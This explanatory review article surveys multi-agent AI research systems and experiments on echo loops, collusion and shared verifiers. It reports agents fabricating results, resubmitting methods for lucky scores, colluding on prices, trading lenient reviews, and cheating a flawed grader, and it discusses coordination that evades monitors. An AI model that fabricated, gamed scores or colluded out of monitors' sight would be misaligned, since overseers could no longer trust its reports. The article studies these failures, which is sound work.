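Station starts with six agents, three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. In each turn, called a tick, every agent reads its new messages and takes its next actions. Agents can send private mail, write on a public forum or meet in a chat room that shows only recent messages. A coding assistant runs experiments for them. When agents have a coherent finding, they submit a paper to the archive, where a reviewer agent judges it by standards modelled on those of a scientific workshop. Later agents can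 read accepted papers and build on them.

New agents cannot see the others' work for their first 20 ticks, so they form some ideas before reading the group's. Each agent leaves after at most 150 ticks. A successor running on the same model can take over its name and private notes and continue its line of research.

Du and Chung added two mechanisms to make agents persist with difficult questions. Once the GPT-5.5 agent has published a paper, it becomes the Supervisor and stops doing research. Every other agent sends the Supervisor a proposal and promises to pursue it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor asks for regular progress reports by mail and refuses almost every request to change direction early. It has much less power than an orchestrator because its instructions forbid it from suggesting topics or methods.

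The other mechanism is a self-assessment called Meta Reflection. Every 50 ticks, each agent must review its recent work as an outside human expert would. The prompt may include questions about whether the agent has overstated a result or dropped an idea too soon. GPT-5.5 writes every assessment, so for most agents it is partly a review by a model other than the one they normally run on.

Du and Chung divided three recent papers on neural networks into 10 to 12 findings each, then gave the agents each paper's research question and materials but not its findings. At the end of a run, another agent combined Station's results into a report, and GPT-5.5 counted how many findings the report stated and supported with evidence. An author of one of the papers checked 66 of these judgements without knowing which system had produced the reports and agreed with 64.

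Station recovered 62.7 percent of the findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a main agent delegates tasks to others, recovered 15.4 percent. AI Scientist-v2, in which a central program directs a tree of experiments, recovered between 14.4 and 20.6 percent, depending on the model. Both of these systems had at least as much experiment time as Station had on average. The table also gives the output tokens per run, in millions.

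| Paper's subject | Station, first 100 ticks | Station, all 300 ticks | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-playing program | 72.4% (3.2–3.5) | 75.8% (7.5–9.0) | 6.1% (3.3–4.3) | 6.1–19.2% (5.3–10.8) |
| Structure in language models' outputs | 70.4% (2.5–4.0) | 70.4% (5.8–11.0) | 33.3% (3.2–4.3) | 32.4–37.0% (7.8–48.6) |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 40.7% (2.8–2.9) | 41.9% (6.5–7.7) | 6.7% (1.8–2.3) | 0.0–11.1% (31.5–60.7) |

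Output tokens don't explain Station's lead. Its full runs used about two to four times as many as Codex, but after 100 ticks it had used about the same number as Codex and had already recovered 61.2 percent of the findings. AI Scientist-v2 often used more than Station. These counts leave out the tokens that agents read.

When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, recovery on the planning paper fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent. The average length of a research project also fell, from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks, as expected without the promise to continue. They removed both mechanisms at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Agents went on to deepen or check their existing work after 72 percent of the reflections, but there is no matching figure for agents that hadn't reflected.

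Even without the two mechanisms, Station recovered about three times as many findings on this paper as its best rival. Most of its lead must therefore come from something else, which could be the archive and the messages, or the mixture of models, the coding assistant or the instructions. No run removed communication between the agents. Du and Chung don't attribute the gains to decentralisation, since the systems also differ in their models and workflows. It would be easy to set up an independent baseline in which the same six agents work without the archive, forum, mail or chat, and the same final agent combines their results.

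Agents still chose many minor questions. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside the paper's findings, and gave 75 percent of them a 1 or 2 out of 5.

A finding accepted into the archive may also fail to hold up. In another run, agents studied how a language model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for cats, to a second model that trains only on number sequences the first one wrote. They found that the trait passed on best when training could adjust a moderate number of parameters, and human researchers reported the same pattern at about the same time. According to Du and Chung, later work found that the pattern disappears when the learning rate suits each setting and there is enough data. A reviewer that only read the paper would have been unlikely to discover this.

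### Exchanging finished papers

Laboratories on AgentRxiv communicate only by uploading papers and do not announce what they are working on. Each laboratory is a simulated team with roles such as PhD student and professor. It reads the literature, runs experiments and uploads a paper, which other laboratories can immediately find through a search for similar text.

Schmidgall and Moor asked one laboratory to find prompting methods that raise the score of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 70.2 percent without special prompting. When the laboratory read five of its earlier papers before writing each new one, the best score rose to 78.2 percent over the course of 40 papers. Without access to earlier papers, the best score levelled off at about 73.4 to 73.8 percent after roughly ten papers. Three more runs with access averaged 77.4 percent, so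 the improvement wasn't due to a single lucky run.

This comparison measures the value of memory more than of communication, because the laboratory read only its own papers. The scores are also somewhat inflated, since each is the best of many attempts on the same 500 problems. The best-scoring method generates several lines of reasoning and combines them by confidence, so part of its gain may come from using more computation per question. On average over five models, it raised scores by one point on the mathematics problems and six on medical exam questions, but slightly lowered them on graduate-level science questions.

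Schmidgall and Moor then had three laboratories share the server. Their best scores averaged 78.7 percent, and the highest was 79.8. The separate runs had averaged 77.4 percent, so sharing between laboratories added 1.3 points, or about six questions out of 500. The three laboratories cost $279.60 in total, hardly more than the $276 for three separate laboratories at $92.00 each.

The laboratories also progressed faster together, reaching 76.2 percent after seven papers, while a single laboratory needed 23. At the average time per paper, this took about 10 hours instead of 29. The count of seven appears to be per laboratory. If so, the three wrote about 21 papers in total, and working together saved time but hardly any work. Some of their experiments overlapped, which is hard to avoid when agents publish only finished work. AutoScientists' queue and the numbered slots in Park and colleagues'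 workspace let agents see plans before anyone carries them out.

Laboratories also sometimes made up their results. When a program failed, the repair module might delete the method being tested and print plausible random numbers instead. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. But papers appeared on the server immediately, so another laboratory could build on an invented result before a person had checked it.

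### Different starting points and a common score

Anthropic's agents can't invent their scores in this way, because a separate server measures each method. In the April study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model provides the training examples for a stronger one. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is 0 if the strong model is no better than the weak one after training, and 1 if it performs as well as it could with perfect examples.

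Each agent had its own workspace and could post findings on a forum, upload code to a common store and submit methods for scoring. Two human researchers had spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. In five more days, the agents reached 0.97. They worked a total of 800 hours, and tokens and training cost about $18,000.

Anthropic also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying tools for examining a model's internals or giving different weights to the training examples. This variety helped. When all the agents started from the same prompt, they soon settled on similar ideas and scored just below 0.7, a little under three times the human score. Imposing a fixed workflow of proposing, planning and then coding seriously hurt results, because agents left to themselves ran small tests before committing to large ones.

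The article reports no score for agents without the forum. Nine agents reached 0.97 with a fast and reliable score, a budget for many attempts and a way to share code, but this result doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

The best method was developed on chat data and worked less well on other tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. This was one method in an early trial, but Anthropic also observed that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. A forum can't correct this tendency if every agent is working towards the same narrow score.

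The August study used several benchmarks at once and measured the effect of the forum directly. Chen and colleagues had groups of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Four other agents first wrote a survey of the literature. Each of the five then repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours:

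1. The agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper. The paper can't change once the result is in, so the agent can't rewrite its reasons afterwards.
2. One monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. Another rejects the method if the code doesn't match the paper.
3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks.
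4. The result and the code go to the forum, and the leaderboard ranks the method.

The best methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) of the gap to a perfect score. The top method for each behaviour also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap on deception over several runs, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20 percent. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, so the comparison is weak evidence of who does better research under equal conditions.

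Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy work without the forum, so that the five agents couldn't read one another's results. The share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. The run without the forum is close to a proper independent baseline, but each condition was run only once. The complete system scored 29.4 percent in a similar test of the literature survey and 26 percent in the main experiment. If these runs had the same settings, chance alone can change the result by about as much as removing the forum did. Chen and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

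The two studies had different results on whether varied starting points help. In the August study, giving the five agents different ideas supplied by human researchers didn't improve their results, and the groups did well even though they tried similar things. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents had all read the same survey, which may have led them to a good method early. In the April study, no established method came close to solving the problem, so searching more widely may have been more useful. Both explanations are guesses, since the studies also used different tasks and models.

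Chen and colleagues also had agents work directly on a production model instead of transferring a method to it. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours they closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agents had optimised for the same automated audit that produced these figures, so the 65 percent may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved.

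The leaderboard also created an incentive to cheat. Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three. Requiring a check with a second seed, as AutoScientists does, would make this less rewarding because one lucky score would no longer be enough to raise a method's rank.

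## Laboratory tests of echo loops and collusion

Nearly all the methods that Chen and colleagues' five copies of Claude tried against sycophancy used the same basic approach. Copies of one model may simply tend to make the same choice, or the agents may have copied whatever stood at the top of the leaderboard. One agent may have known of a drawback and never mentioned it. In the worst case, agents could agree to approve one another's work whatever its quality. From outside, all four groups would look equally united, but each needs a different remedy. Experimenters can tell them apart by changing one condition at a time:

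| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents start out similar | hides the agents' work from one another | they still make the same choices |
| The agents copy | shows colleagues' choices to some agents and not to others | choices converge only where agents can see them |
| Agents don't voice what only they know | makes every agent disclose its facts | accuracy rises sharply |
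| The agents collude | changes what they gain by coordinating | coordination weakens when it no longer pays |

### Similar agents

In an early version of its game-building test, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment. Each had to name its branch (a separate line of changes to the code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". They had little chance to copy one another, since they had all just started. In another test, agents had to build something impressive and could talk to one another. More than half still built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

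These agents shared a model, and a group of different models might vary more. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested this with 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. In their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment, each model read 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond each paper. It did this ten times per paper, with no other answers to copy. A program then scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1.

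| Pairs of hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. For the materials papers, the estimate was 2.9 when all ten came from one model, 3.6 when one came from each of ten models, and 6.5 when the hypotheses were about ten different papers. For the biology papers, the estimates were 2.6, 3.1 and 7.4, in the same order.

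The prompt may have caused some of this similarity. It required a hypothesis based on a gap or open question that the paper identified, and papers often list their open questions near the end. All 12 models could therefore have started from the same paragraph. No human scientists did the task, so we don't know whether ten people would have produced many more ideas. But the experiment shows that adding models from more companies to a group adds much less variety than one might hope.

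Similar choices cause problems when agents share limited resources. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. In one test with the ordinary instructions, agents that had used only server B never chose A in 1,152 decisions. When the instructions explained that A might recover and the report gave the age of each reading, one model chose A 58 percent of the time and another 99 percent.

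Another problem arose once every agent knew that A worked. In the last round, nine jobs remained, and A could process six and B two. Ezaki and colleagues showed all nine agents a record of a job that A had just completed. Four of the five models tested sent nearly every job to A, which completed six, and B sat unused. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average. Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have completed eight. Agents choosing at random, with a 74 percent chance of picking A, would have averaged 7.4.

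These agents went wrong as a group because they all responded to correct evidence in the same way, even though they couldn't see one another's choices. Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 how many agents were competing made no difference. Giving each agent in a group a different random number, with no instructions attached, raised the average number of jobs completed from 6.00 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol's groups and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini's. When all nine agents saw the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12. Haiku ignored the numbers when they came without instructions, but its groups averaged 7.46 jobs when agents had a rule specifying which numbers meant A and which meant B.

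Research agents face the same problem if they all read that a new learning-rate schedule works and spend their next training runs refining it. A queue from which agents claim experiments, as in AutoScientists, prevents this without relying on the agents to differ. Crowding does no harm when there is room for everyone. In Ezaki and colleagues' test, the Haiku groups lost nothing by all choosing A when only six jobs remained.

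### Copying and repeated evidence

An agent that changes its answer after reading its colleagues' answers might have changed it anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* examined 5,200 cases in which a GPT-4o agent belonged to a group that disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the agent changed its answer in 37 percent of cases. In 29 percent of the remaining cases, the agent adopted a colleague's answer when it could see the group's answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. A majority vote was right on 77.35 percent of all the questions both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they read one another's full reasoning, but reading the reasoning took 57 percent more tokens.

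One round of copying may therefore do little harm to a vote. The danger is greater when each agent's choice influences the next. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs from a list of 48, based on their titles and lyrics. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose independently. In eight other "worlds" of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight more, the program also sorted the songs by popularity.

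Any two random halves of the independent agents recommended nearly the same songs, so the agents' underlying preferences were stable. When agents could see the counts, different songs became hits in different worlds. With sorted lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. Recommendations moved much further from independent preferences than in a well-known experiment with people, although the comparison is rough and those people listened to real music. People's choices also tended to recover from early accidents, more so than the agents' choices did.

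More capable models were less prone to herding in this experiment. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for chains of agents that assess applications one after another. Small models agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected 20 percent of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9 percent of the time and corrected almost none. The paper attributes this to capable models writing reasons that later agents find hard to reject. But capable models might also reach the same decision on their own, so agreement alone doesn't show copying. Hashemi and colleagues' independent agents provide the comparison needed to distinguish copying from independent agreement.

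In an echo loop, agents may count one source many times even when they read honestly and carefully. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had agents estimate a quantity from synthetic documents and combined their reports as if each were independent evidence. With one report, the combined estimate's plausible range contained the true value 94 percent of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, this fell to 26 percent, because the range had narrowed without the estimate becoming much more accurate. Spreading a fixed number of reports over 16 separate sources removed the problem. The agents also tended to misread a document in the same way, with a correlation of about 0.72 between their errors. By the formula given earlier, 32 readings of one document are therefore worth about 1.4 independent readings.

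The wording of the reports doesn't show how many sources they came from. Bara tested a program that grouped similar reports and counted the groups. Changing how the reports presented their content shifted the count by 1.4 groups, while quadrupling the true number of sources shifted it by only 0.04. A judge may not notice the repetition either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read one shared feed, and groups accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the decision was made by majority vote or by a judge with access to the original material.

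### Facts that stay with one agent

Groups can fail when a fact doesn't spread, as well as when copying spreads a claim too widely. Anthropic tested this with hidden-profile tasks, in which groups of four agents, each with only some of the facts, chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running on other Claude models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

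With most models, groups scored below the 50 percent expected by chance because the facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option. These results alone don't show whether agents withheld the facts that only they had or ignored what others told them.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether groups fail because agents don't share their facts or because they can't use them. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1 percent accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 percent. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then made every agent post all its facts before the discussion. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1's groups and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the groups had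 failed mainly because agents didn't share them.

Asking agents to share facts worked less well than making them post the facts. On three tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored about 23 percent in ordinary discussion, 37 percent when the prompt warned that members had different information, and 47 percent when it told them to share everything. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the experiment included only a few tasks for each of these sizes. Mythos 5 is newer than these models and scored much better, which suggests that the weakness shrinks as models improve.

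### A lone witness and a lone liar

Another of Anthropic's tests shows the risk of giving more weight to a colleague simply because they disagree with everyone else. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, relying entirely on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. Because the scouts' reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict what others had seen. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

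An agent who contradicts the group may hold the decisive fact in the hidden-profile task, but is the liar in the scout test. Telling agents to trust their colleagues more would therefore help in the first task but make the liar more effective in the second, and telling them to be more suspicious would have the opposite effects.

A group does better if its members can check a claim than if they have to decide how far to trust whoever made it. Suppose agent B alone reports that A's lower error came from a single seed, while agent F falsely reports five successful seeds. Whether an agent believes or distrusts all lone reports, it treats these two the same way. If each report has to link to the training logs, the group can accept B's and reject F's. This works only for facts that are recorded somewhere the group can check. In a hidden profile, only one agent holds the fact by design, so the group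 needs the original document as well as that agent's report.

### Agreeing on prices

The agents in these tests were trying to do the task, even when they failed, but in a pricing game Anthropic gave agents a reason to work together against somebody else. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each had to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

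A price above the competitive level is a clearer sign of collusion than matching prices, since sellers with the same costs can also arrive at the same price by competing. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured prices in a similar game without communication, mostly using DeepSeek-R1 models. Two agents instructed to maximise long-term profit charged about 22 percent more than the competitive price, while two instructed to consider only immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price. Both pairs consisted of similar agents, so similarity alone can't explain the higher prices. The agents maximising long-term profit had future profits to lose in a price war.

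This cooperation was easy to disrupt. Prices were only 10 percent above the competitive level when one agent had a long horizon and the other a short one, and 7 percent above it when one had less data about its rival. Three sellers raised prices by 36 percent, but five raised them by only 3 percent.

The result doesn't carry over directly to research groups. Higher prices helped every seller achieve its assigned goal, at the buyers' expense. Research agents gain nothing by approving a bad result if they share one goal and a reliable verifier checks their work. But if the agents review one another and each agent's success depends on its own accepted findings, they have an incentive to trade lenient reviews.

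*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a system as an academic conference in which fifty language-model agents wrote and reviewed papers for ten rounds. The experimenters told two groups of five agents that they belonged to an informal alliance and offered them the option of giving allies the top score. Members did so in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the run.

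Alliance members also marked down papers by outsiders, which could push a competitor below the acceptance threshold. Those running on a DeepSeek model did so at 75 percent of opportunities, compared with 12 percent for reviewers outside the alliances. With a Qwen model, the figures were 30 and 13 percent. A shared goal explained only part of this. When members had to count only their own acceptances, they still marked down outsiders at 39 percent of opportunities with DeepSeek and 26 percent with Qwen. But the experiment doesn't show that research agents would form alliances unprompted, because the instructions created the alliances and listed the dishonest scores among the choices.

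Assigning reviewers at random makes such an alliance nearly useless in a large community. In a separate simulation with numerical agents, 20 allies among 10,000 reviewers got only 0.24 percent of their papers accepted through collusion. This rose to 71 percent when allies could ask to review one another and the organisers granted 30 percent of the requests. Random assignment protects a small research group much less. If three of nine agents are allied, a randomly chosen reviewer will be an ally for a quarter of the alliance's papers, and with two reviewers per paper, at least one will be an ally for 46 percent of them.

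Reviewers can also be lenient without colluding. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language-model reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by language models than to human-written papers on the same topic, a preference that human reviewers didn't share. Hiding authors' names would make collusion harder but wouldn't remove this preference.

### Remedies

Collecting agents' first answers privately protects against copying. Hashemi and colleagues' independent agents gave stable results, whereas groups that saw running counts often followed their first few members. But answering privately doesn't make similar agents differ, as the hivemind experiment shows, or reveal hidden facts. In three of Li, Naito and Shirado's tasks, GPT-4.1's answers before discussion were right less than 1 percent of the time, so a vote on them would almost always have been wrong.

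Mixing different models is popular, but tests have found limited benefits. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debating and self-correcting teams that combined two models did worse than teams using only the better model in six of eight comparisons, and their members conformed about as much. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that mixed teams produced less varied but higher-quality ideas when they debated than when they only voted. In Keppo and colleagues' game, pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices 21 percent above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

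Giving agents different information or tasks seems more effective. In Ezaki and colleagues' test, random numbers spread jobs across servers. Unequal data also weakened collusion on prices. However, giving agents different information can produce a hidden profile, so a group that uses this remedy needs a rule requiring members to disclose what they find.

Naming the source of each claim is the most direct way to address echo loops. When Bara's program accounted for which reports shared a document and how similar their errors were, its stated confidence again matched its accuracy. Language models may not do this reliably on their own. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites two studies in which models recognised signs of a shared or unreliable source without necessarily using them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that citing a source for a statement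 changes how much weight a model gives it, even if nothing confirms the citation. Having a program check the links and count the sources is therefore safer. If D repeats A's result in a new thread, both posts would carry the same training run number, and the program would count one run.

Results for protected dissent depend on how the protocol creates it. When Li, Naito and Shirado instructed one agent in four to disagree, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23 to 49 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to 31. A permanent opponent can disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts. The researchers got better results by asking every agent for an objection. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from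 4 to 80 percent with GPT-4.1, from 17 to 73 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4 to 74 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

This is unusually direct evidence that a fixed interface can improve a group's judgement, because the models and the facts stayed the same. The protocol was also short, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the improvement. The experiment doesn't show how much the objections contributed, and the success of forced disclosure suggests that most of the improvement came from sharing facts. However, each agent held only a handful of facts, whereas a research agent may have read hundreds of pages and must judge which details the other agents lack.

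Visible channels help people detect collusion more than they prevent it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes open agreement between agents as the easiest form to detect by monitoring messages. It also warns against training agents to avoid the monitor's alarms, because this would encourage them to coordinate in less visible ways. Anthropic's sellers needed no messages to collude, only a public list of prices. Agents could use a public record of reviews in the same way if they learned to reciprocate favourable scores. To catch this, someone has to compare the reviews with an independent measure of quality, for example by rerunning a random sample of approved results on new seeds and checking whose approvals fail most often.

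## Large agent communities: shared discoveries and shared cheating

Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes a platform that anyone's agent can join, whereas in the experiments described so far, one team of researchers chose the agents and decided when they would stop. The company and researchers at Stanford University opened the platform in March 2026 with a list of unsolved mathematical problems. In most of them, the goal is to find the best possible construction, such as the best way to fit 21 circles into a rectangle. Agents running on different models choose a problem and work on it for as long as they like.

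Each problem has a precise statement, a discussion board, a leaderboard and a verifier whose code is public. The verifier immediately scores each solution an agent submits, and other agents can download and improve it. A submission takes first place only if it beats the record by a minimum margin, so tiny numerical differences don't change the ranking.

### From 593 spheres to 604

The platform's best-known result concerns the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. It is 2 on a line, 6 in the plane and 12 in ordinary space, but nobody knows it in 11 dimensions. *Einstein Arena* (Zou, 2026) reports that an arrangement of 582 spheres held the record for about 40 years before researchers reached 592 in 2022. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to evolve programs, then reached 593. The task on EinsteinArena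 was to find an arrangement of 594.

The verifier measured how far an arrangement was from working. If every sphere has radius 1, the centres of the outer spheres lie at distance 2 from the centre of the middle one, and two outer spheres overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. For each of the 176,121 pairs of outer spheres, the verifier calculated how far the distance between centres fell short of 2, so centres 1.99 apart gave a shortfall of 0.01. It then added up the shortfalls. An arrangement is valid only if the total is zero, but an agent could post one with a small total for others to repair. If the verifier had only accepted or rejected arrangements, nobody could have seen which failed arrangements were promising.

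| Agents | Contribution | Total overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | an arrangement that several agents, including CHRONOS, then refined | 0.156 |
| alpha_omega_agents | a different arrangement, posted on 8 April | 0.0119 |
| CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and KawaiiCorgi | successive refinements of the new arrangement | down to about 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| KawaiiCorgi | a version without any overlap | 0 |

At first, several agents made small improvements to Gradient's leading arrangement, but none came near zero overlap. Members of Brackbill and Centola's leaderboard groups similarly all searched close to an early leader. The total overlap fell sharply only when alpha_omega_agents posted an arrangement with a different geometry. Sharing then helped a great deal, as agents kept improving one another's versions and overtaking one another on the leaderboard. An algorithm for solving large systems of equations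 reduced the overlap from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰, and rounding coordinates such as 1.9999 to 2 then removed it.

Meanwhile, the developers had to rewrite the verifier overnight to use 80 digits. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16, which is too few to distinguish such a small overlap from none.

Together AI credits the agents with a valid arrangement of 604 spheres by 11 April. However, the chain of submissions in the table solved the original problem of placing 594. The platform's developers presented the extension to 604 as a follow-up, and it isn't clear how much of that step the agents did. Only one sphere of the increase can therefore be clearly credited to the open community. The other ten depended on its work, because the 594-sphere and 604-sphere arrangements share a core of 496 spheres.

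The centres of these 496 spheres all have whole-number coordinates. Two spheres fit if the inner product of their centres (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is at most 2. The follow-up added 108 centres with their last three coordinates tilted away from the axes. The tilt lowers the largest inner product between a new centre and a core centre from 1 + √2 (about 2.41), at which the spheres would overlap, to 1 + 2√2/3 (about 1.94), at which they fit. Anyone can check all the pairs this way without trusting the agents or the developers. The arrangement may not be the best possible, since mathematicians have only proved that the kissing number is at most 868.

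### How much the community contributed

Zou, who also worked on the Virtual Lab, said that agents working alone could not have reached the result. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the same agents with the same budget but without the forum or access to one another's solutions. AlphaEvolve's 593 can't serve as the baseline because that system used different models and a different amount of computing.

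Even the record of who built on whom is partly inferred. The developers described each arrangement with 140 numbers and linked it to the most similar earlier one if the similarity passed a hand-chosen threshold. If two agents found similar arrangements independently, the record could therefore show one as building on the other. Copying is still the better explanation for the last steps, because the submissions kept the same pattern of 17,088 critical pairs of spheres while the overlap shrank.

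If agents did copy, the downloadable solutions may have mattered more than the discussion. An agent could take the leading arrangement and refine it without reading the posts. In Zou's example of what the forum could add, an agent asked whether anyone had tried a certain family of methods, and others described what they had tried and found. Such answers can keep an agent from repeating a failed search, but we don't know how much work they saved.

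Results on the other problems were mixed. On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, more than ten agents submitted 22 constructions and opened 37 discussion threads. None of the constructions beat the solution that Together AI's own agents had found at the start. Discussion and public solutions were apparently not enough to improve on it, or it was already close to the best possible.

On another problem, the second autocorrelation inequality, agents raised the best known bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.9610 to 0.9626. Solutions are functions made up of many small steps. Together AI's agent doubled the number of steps from 50,000 to 100,000, several agents refined the result, and an agent called ClaudeExplorer then used 400,000. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computing power. A student also advised ClaudeExplorer, so the agents didn't reach the result entirely on their own.

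By May 2026, the platform had produced 12 records. Its developers had chosen problems where a program can quickly compare two solutions, the same feature that helped the mathematicians in Polymath8. Zou reports that the arrangement also worked for kernels, the small programs that perform basic calculations on AI chips. The verifier compiled each kernel, tested it and measured its speed, and some kernels became more than twice as fast. Kernels also have a clear score, so this result provides little evidence about research that lacks one.

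### Communities that rely on reviews

Several other communities take on questions that a program can't score, and their agents review one another's work. Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) announces a "research exchange for AI scientists" from the Harvard laboratory behind AutoScientists. Agents post ideas and findings, comment on other agents' posts, and revise their own after criticism. They can use more than 1,000 scientific tools, and a recurring signal called a heartbeat keeps them working without human prompting.

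In an early test, agents proposed mutations that might improve a protein. Over several rounds, the developers revealed results from earlier laboratory experiments, which the agents used to choose what to try next. *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) reports that the agents found ways to improve the protein's activity, but gives no figures and no comparison with a single agent. Ada Fang, one of the project's leaders, told John that agents left to converse without direction produce nothing useful. Fang also worries that the models are too similar and too agreeable, which fits the "hivemind" experiment described earlier.

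The UChicago Data Science Institute describes a similar network, Agent4Science, where people set up agents with different personalities and expertise. The agents share papers, write detailed reviews and debate. People direct the agents and observe the exchange, but the institute reports no measurements of whether the discussions improve the research.

Other projects copy the scientific journal more closely. *ai agents publishing and reviewing scientific papers* describes a site that accepts a paper once it has enough positive reviews from agents. People can only watch and highlight papers. The stated purpose is to find out which kinds of research the agents can do and whether newer models do it better. agenticpolsci's *Review process* adds screening before review. Twice a day, an editor agent either rejects new manuscripts or sends them to registered reviewer agents. The editor agent then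 makes a decision based on the reviews and enters it in a public record. No humans edit or review the manuscripts.

A count of papers accepted under these rules wouldn't show how many are right. Language-model reviewers tend to favour papers written by language models, and a finding in Station's reviewed archive turned out to depend on the training settings. Judging whether the journals advance research requires some outside check, such as repeating the experiments in a sample of accepted papers.

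### One hundred agents and a flawed grader

A community with a verifier can also accept false results if the verifier is flawed. Google DeepMind published an example in September 2026. The researchers had set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates on mathematics, not how agents cheat.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each had its own mathematical persona and computing environment. They had to prove 71 conjectures written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The problems ranged from simple exercises to unproven conjectures. The agents could post on a public message board, send one another direct messages and read a shared library. When the grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. Agents could also report problems to the organisers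 through a feedback channel.

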